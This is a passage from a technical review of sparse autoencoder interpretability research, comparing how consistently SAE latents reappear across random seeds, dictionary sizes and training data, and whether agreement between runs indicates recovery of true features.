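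A seed test could detect absorption only if it did not lower the loss. If the SAE has no L1 penalty and can use 0.8 latents on average, the true L0 in this example, then the true dictionary, the absorbed one and all the dictionaries in between have zero error. Different seeds could end at different dictionaries, and the disagreement would reveal the ambiguity.

The evidence on whether trained SAEs share absorption errors is only indirect. Paulo and Belrose argue that absorption is not the main cause of disagreement between seeds. Absorption gets worse when fewer latents are active and when training lasts longer, but their SAEs agreed more under both conditions. We would expect this if absorption were a shared error, although it doesn't show that the absorbed latents are the ones that match. Larger dictionaries don't fit the pattern, because they increase absorption and lower agreement. Paulo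 and Belrose found no absorption in their own SAEs, but they caution that the standard test for it was mostly used on another part of the network.

Matryoshka SAEs are partly a response to absorption. They contain small inner dictionaries that have to reconstruct the activation on their own. If A's latent is alone in the inner dictionary, it has to be active on "lion". This constraint brings back some hedging, because the inner dictionary's error is lowest when A's latent tilts about 9 degrees towards B.

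On the SynthSAEBench benchmark, where many features imply others, Matryoshka SAEs had the best GT-MCC among the designs in the original comparison. But on trained models, they agree less than most designs. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports an average agreement of 0.62 for Matryoshka SAEs and 0.74 for TopK on the language model Pythia-160M, and 0.65 and 0.77 on GPT-2. An analyst who chose by agreement would therefore reject the design that best recovered features that imply others. The two results come from different data, so we don't know whether Matryoshka SAEs also recover more on those language models.

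### Choosing *k* by agreement

Since a wrong L0 can cause merging, Song and colleagues suggest trying several values of $k$ and looking for high PW-MCC. To test the effect of a wrong $k$, they used data with 40 true features in 8 dimensions, with 8 features active at a time. They trained five TopK SAEs with 40 latents for each even $k$ from 2 to 16. GT-MCC peaked at the true value of 8, falling steeply below it and more gently above it. They therefore advise choosing $k$ slightly too high when in doubt, at about 1.2 to 1.5 times the best guess.

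This experiment has 8 active features and 8 dimensions. Any 8 linearly independent directions can reproduce any activation in 8 dimensions, so from $k=8$ upwards perfect reconstruction doesn't require the true dictionary. The peak could come from the number of dimensions instead of the true sparsity, and an experiment with more dimensions would separate the two. Chance also raises the scores more than it did in the experiment with 16 features, because a random direction has an average cosine of about 0.76 with the closest of 40 random features.

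The paper is inconsistent about how agreement depends on $k$. The main text says that setting $k$ too low or too high reduces both PW-MCC and GT-MCC, and that the appendix demonstrates this, but the appendix plots only GT-MCC against $k$. The appendix also warns that high PW-MCC with poor reconstruction may mean that $k$ is too low and the SAEs have found a consistent but incomplete set of features. This is the parsimony problem from variable selection. If the warning is right, choosing the $k$ with the highest PW-MCC can give a value that is too low.

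In SAEs trained on real models, agreement depends on $k$. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement on Pythia-160M fell as $k$ rose. Choi and colleagues found the same for TopK SAEs with 3,072 latents on the image model CLIP, where agreement was 0.80 at $k=32$, 0.78 at 64 and 0.65 at 128. With 12,288 latents, it was 0.48, 0.60 and 0.56, so the $k$ that gives the highest agreement depends on dictionary size. These experiments can't show whether agreement is highest at the true L0. Song and colleagues nevertheless chose the settings for their language-model SAEs that gave the highest PW-MCC.

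### Agreement by design

The simplest way to make SAEs agree is to start them from the same weights, as Google DeepMind did with the Gemma Scope collection. Each latent then starts in the same direction in every SAE and will often end near the same local optimum. Latents that training hardly changes will also match across SAEs, regardless of the data. Measuring how much of the agreement between the Gemma Scope SAEs comes from the data would require retraining them with different seeds.

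In 2024, Marks and others proposed training several SAEs together, with a loss term that rewards them for learning similar features. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, say the motivation is the idea that features found in several runs are more likely to be genuine. But SAEs trained this way aren't independent, so their agreement can't support that idea.

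Archetypal SAEs, which Fel and others introduced in 2025, restrict the directions that a latent can take. According to Choi and colleagues, each direction must lie in the convex hull of the activations, so it is a weighted average of activations. The method summarises the data with *k*-means cluster centres and builds the dictionary from those.

The "lion" example shows how such a constraint can produce agreement across seeds without recovering the true features. The only activations in that example are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and every weighted average of these contains at least as much of A as of B. A latent that strictly satisfies the constraint therefore can't come closer than 45 degrees to B, whatever the seed. In the first example, where B sometimes occurs alone, the constraint allows the true dictionary. Whether the constraint excludes a true feature depends on whether that feature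 is an average of activations, which nobody can check on a language model.

Song and colleagues say that archetypal SAEs may gain stability by giving up some representational power. Choi and colleagues tried to include these SAEs in experiments with known features but could not get stable enough results, so their comparison omits this method.

Weight regularisation penalises large weights in the SAE. Jedryszek and Crook tested a penalty on the squared weights in TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents, trained on the small language model Pythia-70M. They compared three seeds and counted a latent as alive if its encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.1. Among live latents, the penalty raised the fraction shared across seeds from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent.

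The penalty also reduced most latents to zero, leaving only 1,699 of 16,384 alive at $k=40$. Two per cent of 16,384 is about 330 latents, and 35 per cent of 1,699 is about 600, so the number of shared latents rose much less than the fraction did. Much of the improvement comes from the smaller denominator. Jedryszek and Crook interpret the penalty mainly as an automatic way to choose a smaller dictionary. They suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn similar features, but they did not train one.

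The size of the gain also depends on the measure. In an experiment on images of handwritten digits, the penalty raised the fraction of live latents shared between runs from 1.7 to 22.5 per cent, but the average cosine similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour in another run fell from 0.48 to 0.39.

Jedryszek and Crook did not test the penalty on data with known features, so its effect on recovering such features is unknown. They did test whether latents could be used to steer the language model, by adding a latent's direction to the model's activations while it wrote. Another model judged that the text had changed in relation to the latent's explanation in 6.3 per cent of attempts without the penalty and 13.0 per cent with it.

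However, the second figure leaves out 115 of the 300 sampled latents, for which the automatic method found no valid explanation. All 300 latents from the ordinary SAE had one. If we count those 115 latents as failures, the rate with the penalty is 8.0 per cent, only slightly better than without it.

### A method that improves both

Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), which Choi and colleagues propose in the same paper, improved agreement and recovery together on synthetic data. An ordinary SAE computes its latent values in a single pass through the encoder. ConSDL has no encoder. For each activation $x$ and the current dictionary $D$, it solves

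$$a(x)=\arg\min_{a\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\lVert x-b-Da\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_i a_i ,$$

where $b$ is the decoder's offset. This is the Lasso with latents in place of variables and no negative coefficients. ConSDL then recomputes the non-zero values without the penalty, which corrects the shrinkage, and adjusts the dictionary to reduce the reconstruction error. It also penalises latents that are active on the same input and point in similar directions. Training repeats these steps, and takes roughly ten times as long per token as a TopK SAE at the largest dictionary size tested on Pythia-160M.

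Choi and colleagues tested the idea that inaccurate latent values push the dictionary in wrong directions that differ between runs. Their data had 3,072 to 12,288 true features in 768 dimensions, with about 60 active at a time. In some settings all features were equally common, and in others a few were far more common than the rest. The dictionaries always had the right size. The table shows the results for 6,144 features with fairly uneven frequencies. Recovery and agreement are average cosines after one-to-one matching, like GT-MCC and PW-MCC, and the last column gives the correlation between the activation values of matched latents.

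| Method | Recovery | Agreement between seeds | Correlation of activation values between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConSDL | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| TopK | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Matryoshka | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| iSAE (Nelson and colleagues) | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| Standard, with L1 penalty | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.10 |

ConSDL passes the test here because its higher agreement comes with higher recovery. Across all 16 settings, its recovery was between 0.92 and 1.00 and its agreement between 0.91 and 1.00. Its lead over TopK was largest for the bigger dictionaries. With 9,216 equally common features, TopK had a recovery of 0.23 and an agreement of 0.15, while ConSDL scored 0.99 on both.

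Matching pursuit SAEs fail the test because they have the highest agreement of the six SAE designs in the table but the lowest recovery. An analyst who chose a design by agreement would therefore pick the one with the worst recovery. The pattern repeats in 9 of the 16 settings, where their agreement was between 0.50 and 0.64 but their recovery was between 0.18 and 0.25. Unrelated directions would score about 0.13 on both measures.

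The cause is unclear. Some of these dictionaries contain many near-duplicates, but others contain few. One possibility is that many latents in every run point partly towards the average activation, which is not zero because all feature amounts in these data are positive. The correlation of activation values between seeds was at most 0.12 in these nine settings, so comparing activations as well as directions would have exposed this failure.

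Agreement also exceeded recovery for standard SAEs in all eight settings with the most uneven frequencies, though only by 0.01 to 0.06. These are further counterexamples to the idea that agreement is a lower bound on recovery.

Choi and colleagues report a correlation of 0.90 between agreement and recovery across methods and settings, and of 0.99 for the activation values. These correlations are partly due to some settings being harder than others for nearly every ordinary design, which lowers both scores. They are therefore less useful for choosing between several methods on the same data, which is the choice researchers face in practice. The iSAE results also show that a method's agreement on one kind of data may not carry over to another. Nelson and colleagues designed iSAE for consistency and tested it on features with positive and negative amounts, but it did worse than TopK here, where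 all amounts are positive.

The synthetic data also leave out the main causes of shared error. The features are active independently, so no correlations favour merging or hedging, and no feature implies another. ConSDL has no obvious protection against absorption. In the "lion" example, the true dictionary and the absorbed one both have zero reconstruction error. The penalty on similar directions doesn't distinguish them either, because the absorbed dictionary's two latents are never active together.

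On trained models, we can measure only agreement. ConSDL's agreement averaged 0.84 over two image models and two language models, compared with 0.73 for TopK and 0.82 for matching pursuit. Its activation values had a correlation of 0.78 between seeds, compared with 0.69 for TopK and 0.49 for matching pursuit. ConSDL often has several specific latents where another SAE has one general latent. On Pythia-160M, for example, a single "baseball" latent in a standard SAE corresponded to seven ConSDL latents for topics such as team names, pitching and field positions. We can't tell from the agreement between seeds whether the general or the specific latents are closer to the model's features.

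Near-duplicate latents raise average agreement if they copy directions that every run finds, because each copy counts as another good match. When Choi and colleagues trained without the penalty on similar directions, agreement was 0.85 instead of 0.78 on CLIP and 0.84 instead of 0.81 on Pythia-160M, both with 12,288 latents. The dictionaries trained without the penalty contained 5,564 and 3,191 near-duplicates, while the full method left at most one. Removing the duplicates at the strictest setting lowered agreement to 0.78 and 0.79.

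## Agreement between seeds in trained language models

Published agreement between seeds ranges from 30 per cent of latents to more than 90 per cent, and findings differ on which SAE designs are most stable. Much of the spread comes from differences in dictionary size, sparsity and scoring.

### How many latents return

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of a feed-forward block in the language model Pythia-160M. A feed-forward block is the part of a layer that processes each token separately. They used the same 8 billion tokens for both SAEs, but only 42 per cent of the latents were shared. On Llama 3 8B, a model about fifty times larger, two SAEs with 131,000 latents shared 30 per cent.

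Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. About 35 per cent of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42 per cent chance of a match in each run, independently of the other runs, only $0.58^8$, or 1.3 per cent, would remain unmatched. Latents must therefore differ greatly in how often they recur. The unmatched share fell slowly as they added seeds, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline significantly better than one that falls to zero. Some latents may therefore stay unmatched however many seeds we try, although this extrapolates from only nine runs.

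Gerasimov and colleagues used 96 SAEs on GPT-2 to estimate how often each latent reappears. The average probability was about 0.75, which means that about 75 per cent of one SAE's latents have a counterpart in a typical other SAE. This can be compared with the 42 per cent, except that here only the decoder directions had to match. About 52 per cent of latents were stable, 10 per cent were unstable, and the rest fell in between.

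Song and colleagues report averages instead. Their TopK SAEs reached a PW-MCC of 0.82 on Pythia-160M with three seeds, and 0.79 on Gemma 2 2B with two.

| Study (TopK SAEs) | Language model | Latents | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Shared latents | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | Shared latents | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Mean reappearance probability | 0.75 |
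| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 16,384 | PW-MCC | 0.82 |
| Song and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 65,536 | PW-MCC | 0.79 |

The choice of measure does not fully explain the difference between the two results for Pythia-160M. Song and colleagues also found that 83 per cent of the matched pairs from two of their SAEs had a cosine similarity of at least 0.58. Together with the average of 0.82, this implies that between 54 and 83 per cent of the pairs reached the usual cut-off of 0.7, compared with 42 per cent in Paulo and Belrose's study. But Song and colleagues' SAEs had half as many latents and used a different part of the network, the residual stream, which carries the running total of all the layers' outputs. Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder directions to match.

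### Why the studies rank the designs differently

Song and colleagues compared seven designs. The table shows six of them, with the setting used for each in brackets.

| Design | PW-MCC, Pythia-160M | PW-MCC, Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 (*k* = 20) | 0.79 (*k* = 80) |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 (*k* = 20) | 0.74 (*k* = 80) |
| Gated | 0.74 (penalty 0.06) | 0.70 (penalty 0.04) |
| Matryoshka | 0.63 (*k* = 20) | 0.58 (*k* = 80) |
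| JumpReLU | 0.49 (target L0 = 40) | 0.74 (target L0 = 40) |
| Standard, with L1 penalty | 0.47 (penalty 0.06) | 0.57 (penalty 0.03) |

TopK comes first on both models and the standard design comes last. Gerasimov and colleagues found the opposite on GPT-2, with the same dictionary size as in the Pythia experiment:

| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
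| Standard, with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Standard, with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

Paulo and Belrose also found that SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity.

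Dead latents probably explain much of the conflict. PW-MCC averages over every latent, including those that are never active. Song and colleagues report that their standard and JumpReLU SAEs had more dead and rarely active latents than their TopK SAEs, and that these latents lowered the average. For example, dead latents might match no better than unrelated directions, at about 0.13. If they make up 40 per cent of a dictionary and the live latents have an average similarity of 0.70, PW-MCC is 0.47, the same as for the standard design on Pythia-160M.

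Gerasimov and colleagues, by contrast, used an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents. Only 0.3 per cent of the latents in their sparser L1 SAE were unstable, so few can have stayed near their random starting directions. Both studies could therefore be right if L1 training produces stable latents when the latents stay alive. Recomputing Song and colleagues' PW-MCC on live latents alone would test this.

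Measured agreement also depends on whether a study averages similarities or counts the latents above a threshold. Ghosh and colleagues compared a BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. The average similarity of matched decoder directions was 0.454, close to the 0.47 of Song and colleagues' standard SAEs, but the two BatchTopK SAEs shared only 2.2 per cent of their latents. An average of 0.47 that includes many similarities near zero must also include many much higher ones, so the standard SAEs probably shared far more than 2.2 per cent. The exact cut-off matters less, since the designs kept the same order when Gerasimov and colleagues varied theirs.

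Song and colleagues chose settings by PW-MCC, which also affects the comparison. On Pythia-160M, this led them to use the smallest of six values of *k* (20 to 640) for TopK and the strongest of six L1 penalties for the standard design. Both were at the end of the range, so even sparser SAEs might have scored higher. Because *k* was chosen this way, TopK was compared at a value that favours agreement. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment, the share of stable TopK latents fell from 62 to 50 per cent as *k* rose from 32 to 80, while explained variance rose from 0.862 to 0.902.

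Choosing settings this way risks the parsimony problem, but it does not always favour the sparsest SAE. On Gemma 2 2B, it gave a *k* of 80 and a mid-range penalty.

The L1 SAEs in Gerasimov and colleagues' table raise the same concern, because they may be more stable only by leaving out whatever is hard to learn consistently. At an L0 of 62, the L1 SAE explains 0.833 of the variance, while TopK explains 0.892 with 64 active latents. But this accounts for at most part of the L1 SAE's advantage, which remains when both designs reconstruct about equally well. The L1 SAE with an L0 of 91 and the TopK SAE with a *k* of 32 explain 0.856 and 0.862 of the variance, but 76 per cent of latents are stable in the L1 SAE and 62 per cent in the TopK SAE. The stable shares for JumpReLU and TopK also differ by 10 percentage points when both explain 0.902 of the variance.

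The L1 penalty shrinks activation values, which worsens the reconstruction even when every direction is correct. Lower explained variance therefore does not necessarily mean that features are missing either.

Other changes improve stability but worsen reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues tried a loss that gives more weight to errors in directions where activations vary little. Increasing this weight left fewer latents unstable but substantially reduced explained variance. Song and colleagues saw no strong trade-off in their experiments, where designs with similar reconstruction could have very different PW-MCCs, but they don't rule one out in other settings.

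The ranking also depends on the language model. JumpReLU is nearly last on Pythia-160M but ties with BatchTopK for second place on Gemma 2 2B. Even a ranking that held across models would not show which design recovers more, because the designs ranked differently on agreement than on recovery in Choi and colleagues' synthetic experiment.

### Dictionary size and the parsimony problem

A small dictionary is the closest SAE equivalent of a variable selection method that selects too few variables. If small dictionaries agree more across seeds, researchers who choose a dictionary size by agreement will tend to choose one that leaves features out.

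In several studies, smaller dictionaries agree more between seeds. Paulo and Belrose found that the shared fraction on Pythia-160M fell as they added latents. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs on the output of Gemini Embedding 2, a model that turns a whole text into a single vector. When they changed the seed, 91.8 per cent of latents matched in an SAE with 512 latents, compared with 54.5 per cent in one with 32,768. The larger SAE also had a *k* of 64 instead of 32, which may explain part of the fall.

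Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) trained the smallest dictionary, a TopK SAE with 15 latents, in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They wanted a short list of the kinds of step that a reasoning model takes, so they kept the dictionary small and trained it on the model's activations averaged over each sentence. Across five seeds, an average of 93.3 per cent of latents matched, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.886.

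The number of matched latents shows the opposite trend:

| Latents | Matched across seeds | Number matched |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 93.3% | 14 |
| 512 | 91.8% | 470 |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 17,900 |

Suppose Gemini's vectors contain 100,000 true features, and a latent is correct exactly when it matches across seeds. The SAE with 512 latents has a precision of 0.92 but a recall of 0.005, giving an F-measure of 0.009 and a G-measure of 0.07. The larger SAE has a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.18, giving an F of 0.27 and a G of 0.31. The smaller dictionary would rank higher on agreement, although the larger one is far better on both F and G.

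If there are only 500 true features, the order of the F scores reverses. The smaller SAE could have found 470 of them, for an F of 0.93. The larger one could find at most 500 distinct features, so its F could not exceed 0.03. The same agreement figures are compatible with both cases, and nobody knows how many true features there are or which latents are correct. Matched latents can share an error, and unmatched ones can be true features that only one run had room for. The fall in agreement is therefore consistent with the parsimony problem but cannot show that small dictionaries have lower recall.

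Small dictionaries may also agree closely because of their size. Gemini's vectors have 3,072 dimensions, so the SAE with 512 latents has fewer directions than dimensions, while the one with 32,768 latents has over ten times as many directions as dimensions. A dictionary smaller than the space may behave somewhat like PCA, which agrees perfectly across runs whether or not it finds the true features. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that the geometry of the activations determines their 15 latents more than the seed does, but this is also true of PCA's directions.

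Peng and colleagues found that most latents in a small dictionary had matches in larger ones. About 73 per cent of the latents in a 4,096-latent Gemini SAE had a match in each of five larger SAEs, the largest with 131,072 latents. For a second embedding model, the figure was 69 per cent.

They explain this with a theorem about nearly optimal dictionaries. Suppose that activations are sparse sums of fixed true features, that the SAE has the right sparsity, and that no feature nearly always accompanies another. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs that contain feature $i$, with the features ordered from most to least common. A dictionary of $m$ latents then recovers every feature for which

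$$p_i\ \ge\ C\sum_{j>m}p_j ,$$

where $C$ is a constant that does not depend on $m$. The sum is the combined frequency of all the features beyond the $m$ most common, so it shrinks as the dictionary grows. On this account, a small dictionary is a correct but incomplete list of the most common features.

The results agree with that prediction, but PCA passes the same test, because its first 512 components stay the same when more are added. Survival across sizes is stronger evidence than survival across seeds, but it doesn't show that the surviving directions are true features, and Peng and colleagues assume in their theorem that true features exist.

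On models that generate text, the effect of dictionary size is less regular. Gerasimov and colleagues increased the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents in nine combinations of model and layer. The share of stable latents fell in seven and rose in two, while the share of unstable latents rose in five and fell in four. The largest rise in the unstable share was in layer 7 of Pythia-160M, from 6 to 47 per cent, and the largest fall was in layer 4 of GPT-2, from 22 to 9 per cent. Some of this variation may be due to noise or differences in procedure, because they report 52 per cent of latents as stable in one table and 45 per cent in another for the same GPT-2 layer, dictionary size and *k*. But the number of stable latents rose in all nine cases, by a factor of at least 2.4, so the larger dictionary is the better choice for someone who wants as many repeatable latents as possible, even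 where its rate of agreement is lower.

### Common latents return more often

Song and colleagues grouped the matched latents of two TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M by how often they were active, using the less active latent of each pair:

| Activations per million tokens | Matched pairs | Mean cosine similarity | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
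| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 | 0.09 |

Similarity between seeds rises steadily with how often a latent is active. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same tendency in GPT-2, where stable latents were active on 0.44 per cent of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18 per cent. In Peng and colleagues' SAEs, too, latents that were active more often were more likely to persist in larger dictionaries.

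However, frequency explains little of the difference between individual latents. The standard deviations in the table are large compared with the gaps between the means, and frequency group accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variance in similarity, as calculated from these figures. Many rare latents match well and many common ones do not. In Paulo and Belrose's results, the most active latents in the base SAE appeared in all eight others and the least active in none, but many latents without a counterpart were active more often than those found in every run.

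SAEs also recovered common features better in the synthetic experiments, so stability may be a sign of correctness among common latents. But a researcher who keeps only stable latents will tend to discard rare features, including true ones. The variable selection methods that consistently missed true variables with small coefficients had a similar problem. For example, Song and colleagues write that features for minority groups or for languages with little training text may be less consistent, so an analysis that relies on consistency could overlook them.

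### Longer training

In Song and colleagues' experiment, agreement between seeds rose during training for all seven SAE designs, and it was still rising for BatchTopK when training ended. Paulo and Belrose likewise found more agreement after longer training on Pythia-160M. Their main SAEs were trained on 8 billion tokens, sixteen times as many as Song and colleagues' SAEs, so short training is unlikely to explain why only 42 per cent of their latents matched.

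Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens to see how far this improvement goes. The unstable share fell quickly at first and then levelled off at about 8 per cent. The stable share was still growing at 10 billion tokens, but its growth was slowing. More training therefore seems to move latents from the middle group into the stable one, while some latents keep changing from seed to seed.

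A rise in agreement during training does not show that the latents are getting closer to true features. In Tajfar and Tajfar's synthetic experiment, agreement rose slightly while recovery of the true features fell. In a language model, we would see only the rise in agreement.

### More data and different data

Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of training data. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with an SAE of the same design trained on 500 million:

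| Training tokens | Shared latents, BatchTopK | Shared latents, ReLU with L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Training on more data brought the latents of both designs closer to those of the reference, although reconstruction was already close to the reference's at 25 million tokens. The L1 design again showed more agreement, but the two designs may differ greatly in sparsity. The BatchTopK SAEs in the study had a *k* of 80 or 160, while a ReLU SAE with the weakest penalty activated about 1,300 latents per token.

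It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from more varied data and how much from longer training. The paper says that the number of training steps was the same for every amount of data, but also that each selected activation was used only once. These cannot both be true if the batch size is constant.

These runs also seem to have started from the same weights. The paper prints three example pairs of matched latents, and in two of them the latent has the same position in both dictionaries (positions 2782 and 1507). With at least 16,384 positions, that would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different random weights. The experiment therefore probably changes the data but not the seed, and the shared starting weights may have raised the agreement.

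Peng and colleagues varied the training text and used a different seed for each run. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections: a full set of 13 datasets, the datasets built from Wikipedia, those not built from it, and two random groups. Between 26 and 59 per cent of directions matched, depending on the pair of collections. Only two of the ten possible pairs have no data in common, so overlapping data may have raised the match rate for some of the other pairs.

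They also ran PCA on each collection. At most 15 per cent of its directions matched between collections, and the median was 1 per cent. PCA gives the same directions every time it is run on the same data, so it would rank above every SAE in a seed test, even though it ranks far below them when the data differ.

Comparing SAEs trained on different text is a harder test than changing the seed, because it can reveal errors caused by patterns in one kind of text. If two features usually occur together in Wikipedia articles but not elsewhere, an SAE trained on Wikipedia may merge them, while an SAE trained on other text is less likely to. The test still cannot detect merging caused by patterns common to all the collections, or errors caused by the loss. It also misses some true features, since a feature common in one collection and rare in another may appear in only one of the two dictionaries.

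## Features that change between runs but may reflect real structure

A latent that does not reappear under a new seed may still reflect real structure. A dictionary with too many or too few latents can change between runs even when many of its latents are close to true features. Latents from different runs can also describe the same region of activation space using different directions, so the latents change even though the underlying structure is the same.

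### One plane, many descriptions

Suppose that part of a network's activity lies in a plane. Run A describes it with the latents $a_1=(1,0)$ and $a_2=(0,1)$. Run B uses the same pair turned clockwise by 45 degrees, $b_1=(0.71,-0.71)$ and $b_2=(0.71,0.71)$. Both can reconstruct the activation $(3,1)$ exactly:

$$(3,1)=3a_1+1a_2=1.41\,b_1+2.83\,b_2 .$$

*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) gives the general rule. If the columns of $D$ are perpendicular and have length one, and $Q$ is a rotation, then the dictionary $D'=DQ$ satisfies

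$$D'D'^{\top}=DQQ^{\top}D^{\top}=DD^{\top},$$

so both dictionaries give the same reconstruction for every input. The latent values change from $z$ to $Q^{\top}z$. A classifier that reads all the latents together loses nothing, but one that reads a single latent may get worse.

Sparsity can favor one run's latents over the other's. If the activation $(3,0)$ sometimes occurs, run A uses one latent for it and run B uses two, so the L1 penalty is 3 for A and 4.24 for B. The theorem by Nelson and colleagues includes a condition of this kind, that no two latents always occur together. But if the activations lie evenly around a circle, no rotation is sparser than any other, and the seed determines which rotation a run learns.

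Latent activations in an ordinary SAE can't be negative, so it needs at least three latents to cover a plane. Suppose run A has latents pointing at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and run B has them at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can reproduce every point in the plane using at most two latents at a time. The highest cosine similarity between the runs is 0.5, so they share no latents at the usual cut-off of 0.7, although they describe the same plane.

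### Unstable latents in GPT-2

Gerasimov and colleagues looked for shared subspaces in their 96 GPT-2 SAEs. They first measured how many dimensions the stable and unstable latents occupy, using the effective rank. If $\sigma_k$ are the singular values of a matrix of latent directions, and $p_k=\sigma_k/\sum_j\sigma_j$, then

$$\text{effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\Big).$$

Directions that spread equally over $r$ perpendicular axes have an effective rank of $r$. In equal-sized samples from GPT-2's 768-dimensional space, the effective rank was about 620 for stable latents, about 500 for unstable latents, and about 450 for latents that reappeared in at most 1 per cent of the other runs. Untrained latents point in random directions, so their effective rank would probably be at least as high as that of the stable latents. The unstable latents are therefore unlikely to be just left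 over from random initialization.

The subspaces also recur across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main axes of the unstable latents in one run captured the unstable latents of other runs nearly as well as those runs' own axes did. They also trained a classifier to recognise unstable latents from their directions, and it worked about as well on other seeds as on the seed it was trained on. Its F1 was 0.67 to 0.73, depending on how strictly they defined "unstable", compared with roughly 0.2 for labelling every latent unstable.

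These subspaces are still very large. A random subspace with 500 of the 768 dimensions contains, on average, 65 per cent of the squared length of any direction, so some overlap between runs is inevitable. The result shows that unstable latents tend to lie in certain parts of the space, but not that a particular small group of them describes one concept.

The paper tests the idea on a smaller scale with a synthetic model that has 100 true features in 32 dimensions. Of these, 80 have unrestricted directions and 20 lie in one shared plane. Each activation is the sum of eight features, each with a coefficient of 1. TopK latents for the 80 unrestricted features reappeared under almost every seed and matched the true directions almost exactly. Latents for the other 20 reappeared with a probability of about 0.25 and matched the true directions poorly. As a group, however, the latents for these 20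 features spanned subspaces that were more similar across seeds than expected by chance.

Rotation within the plane can't fully explain a figure as low as 0.25. If each run had 20 latents at random angles in the plane, a latent would almost always have a counterpart within 46 degrees, which is close enough to match at a cut-off of 0.7. The probability of a match would be 0.25 if the other run had only one latent in the plane. Perhaps a few latents are enough to cover the plane, and the rest end up partly or wholly outside it.

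In this model, the region contains 20 true features even though its latents are unstable. The instability correctly indicates that the latents are poor copies of those features. Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered the features by selecting activations with exactly one active unstable latent, adding the SAE's reconstruction error back to that latent's contribution, and clustering the results. The cluster centres were much closer to the true features than the latents were. However, the method requires the number of features to be specified, and putting the centres into the SAE and retraining its encoder did not improve explained variance. They also caution that the model shows one way instability can arise and does not prove that every unstable latent in a language model arises this way.

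### Removing stable and unstable latents

Even if unstable latents reflect real structure, the network may make little use of it. To test this, Gerasimov and colleagues set groups of latents to zero and measured the damage. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one because unstable latents are active less often. Removing 100 stable latents turns off an average of 0.44 active latents per token, and removing 400 unstable ones turns off 0.72. Removing four times as many therefore more than offsets their lower frequency, and the excess makes some allowance for their weaker activations.

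They measured explained variance, and also GPT-2's next-token prediction error when the SAE's reconstruction, without the removed latents, replaced the original activation. Removing unstable latents had little effect on either measure, while removing a quarter as many stable latents did much more damage. These results are averages over random groups of latents and all kinds of text, so a few unstable latents could still matter a great deal for particular words.

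A dictionary can also work nearly as well without most of the least stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built new dictionaries of the usual size from the latents that reappeared most often. After brief further training, these dictionaries explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. Dictionaries built from the latents that reappeared least often did worse than a randomly initialized SAE given the same amount of training. But the further training made some of the selected latents less stable, which Gerasimov and colleagues take as a sign that less stable directions can help reconstruction.

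The abstract of the paper's conference version recommends using stability as a "practical faithfulness filter". In the synthetic model, this filter would remove most of the latents for a fifth of the true features, along with the only indication that those features exist.

### Concepts that form curves

Some concepts may not correspond to single directions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined activations of the language model Llama 3.1 8B for concepts whose values vary gradually. The activations for days of the week form a ring, and those for colours form a curved surface. The researchers call such shapes manifolds. When they moved an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's predictions also changed gradually, which is evidence that the model uses the shape.

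An SAE can represent a ring in several ways. A small fixed group of latents can span the ring's plane and be active together at every point, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture. Or each latent can cover one stretch of the ring, which they call tiling. Dilution is a mixture of the two, with many overlapping latents active at each point. They argue that features can change between runs because different starting weights may lead to "different but equally valid decompositions". Their experiments examine how SAEs represent shapes such as rings, so they infer the link to seeds from the geometry.

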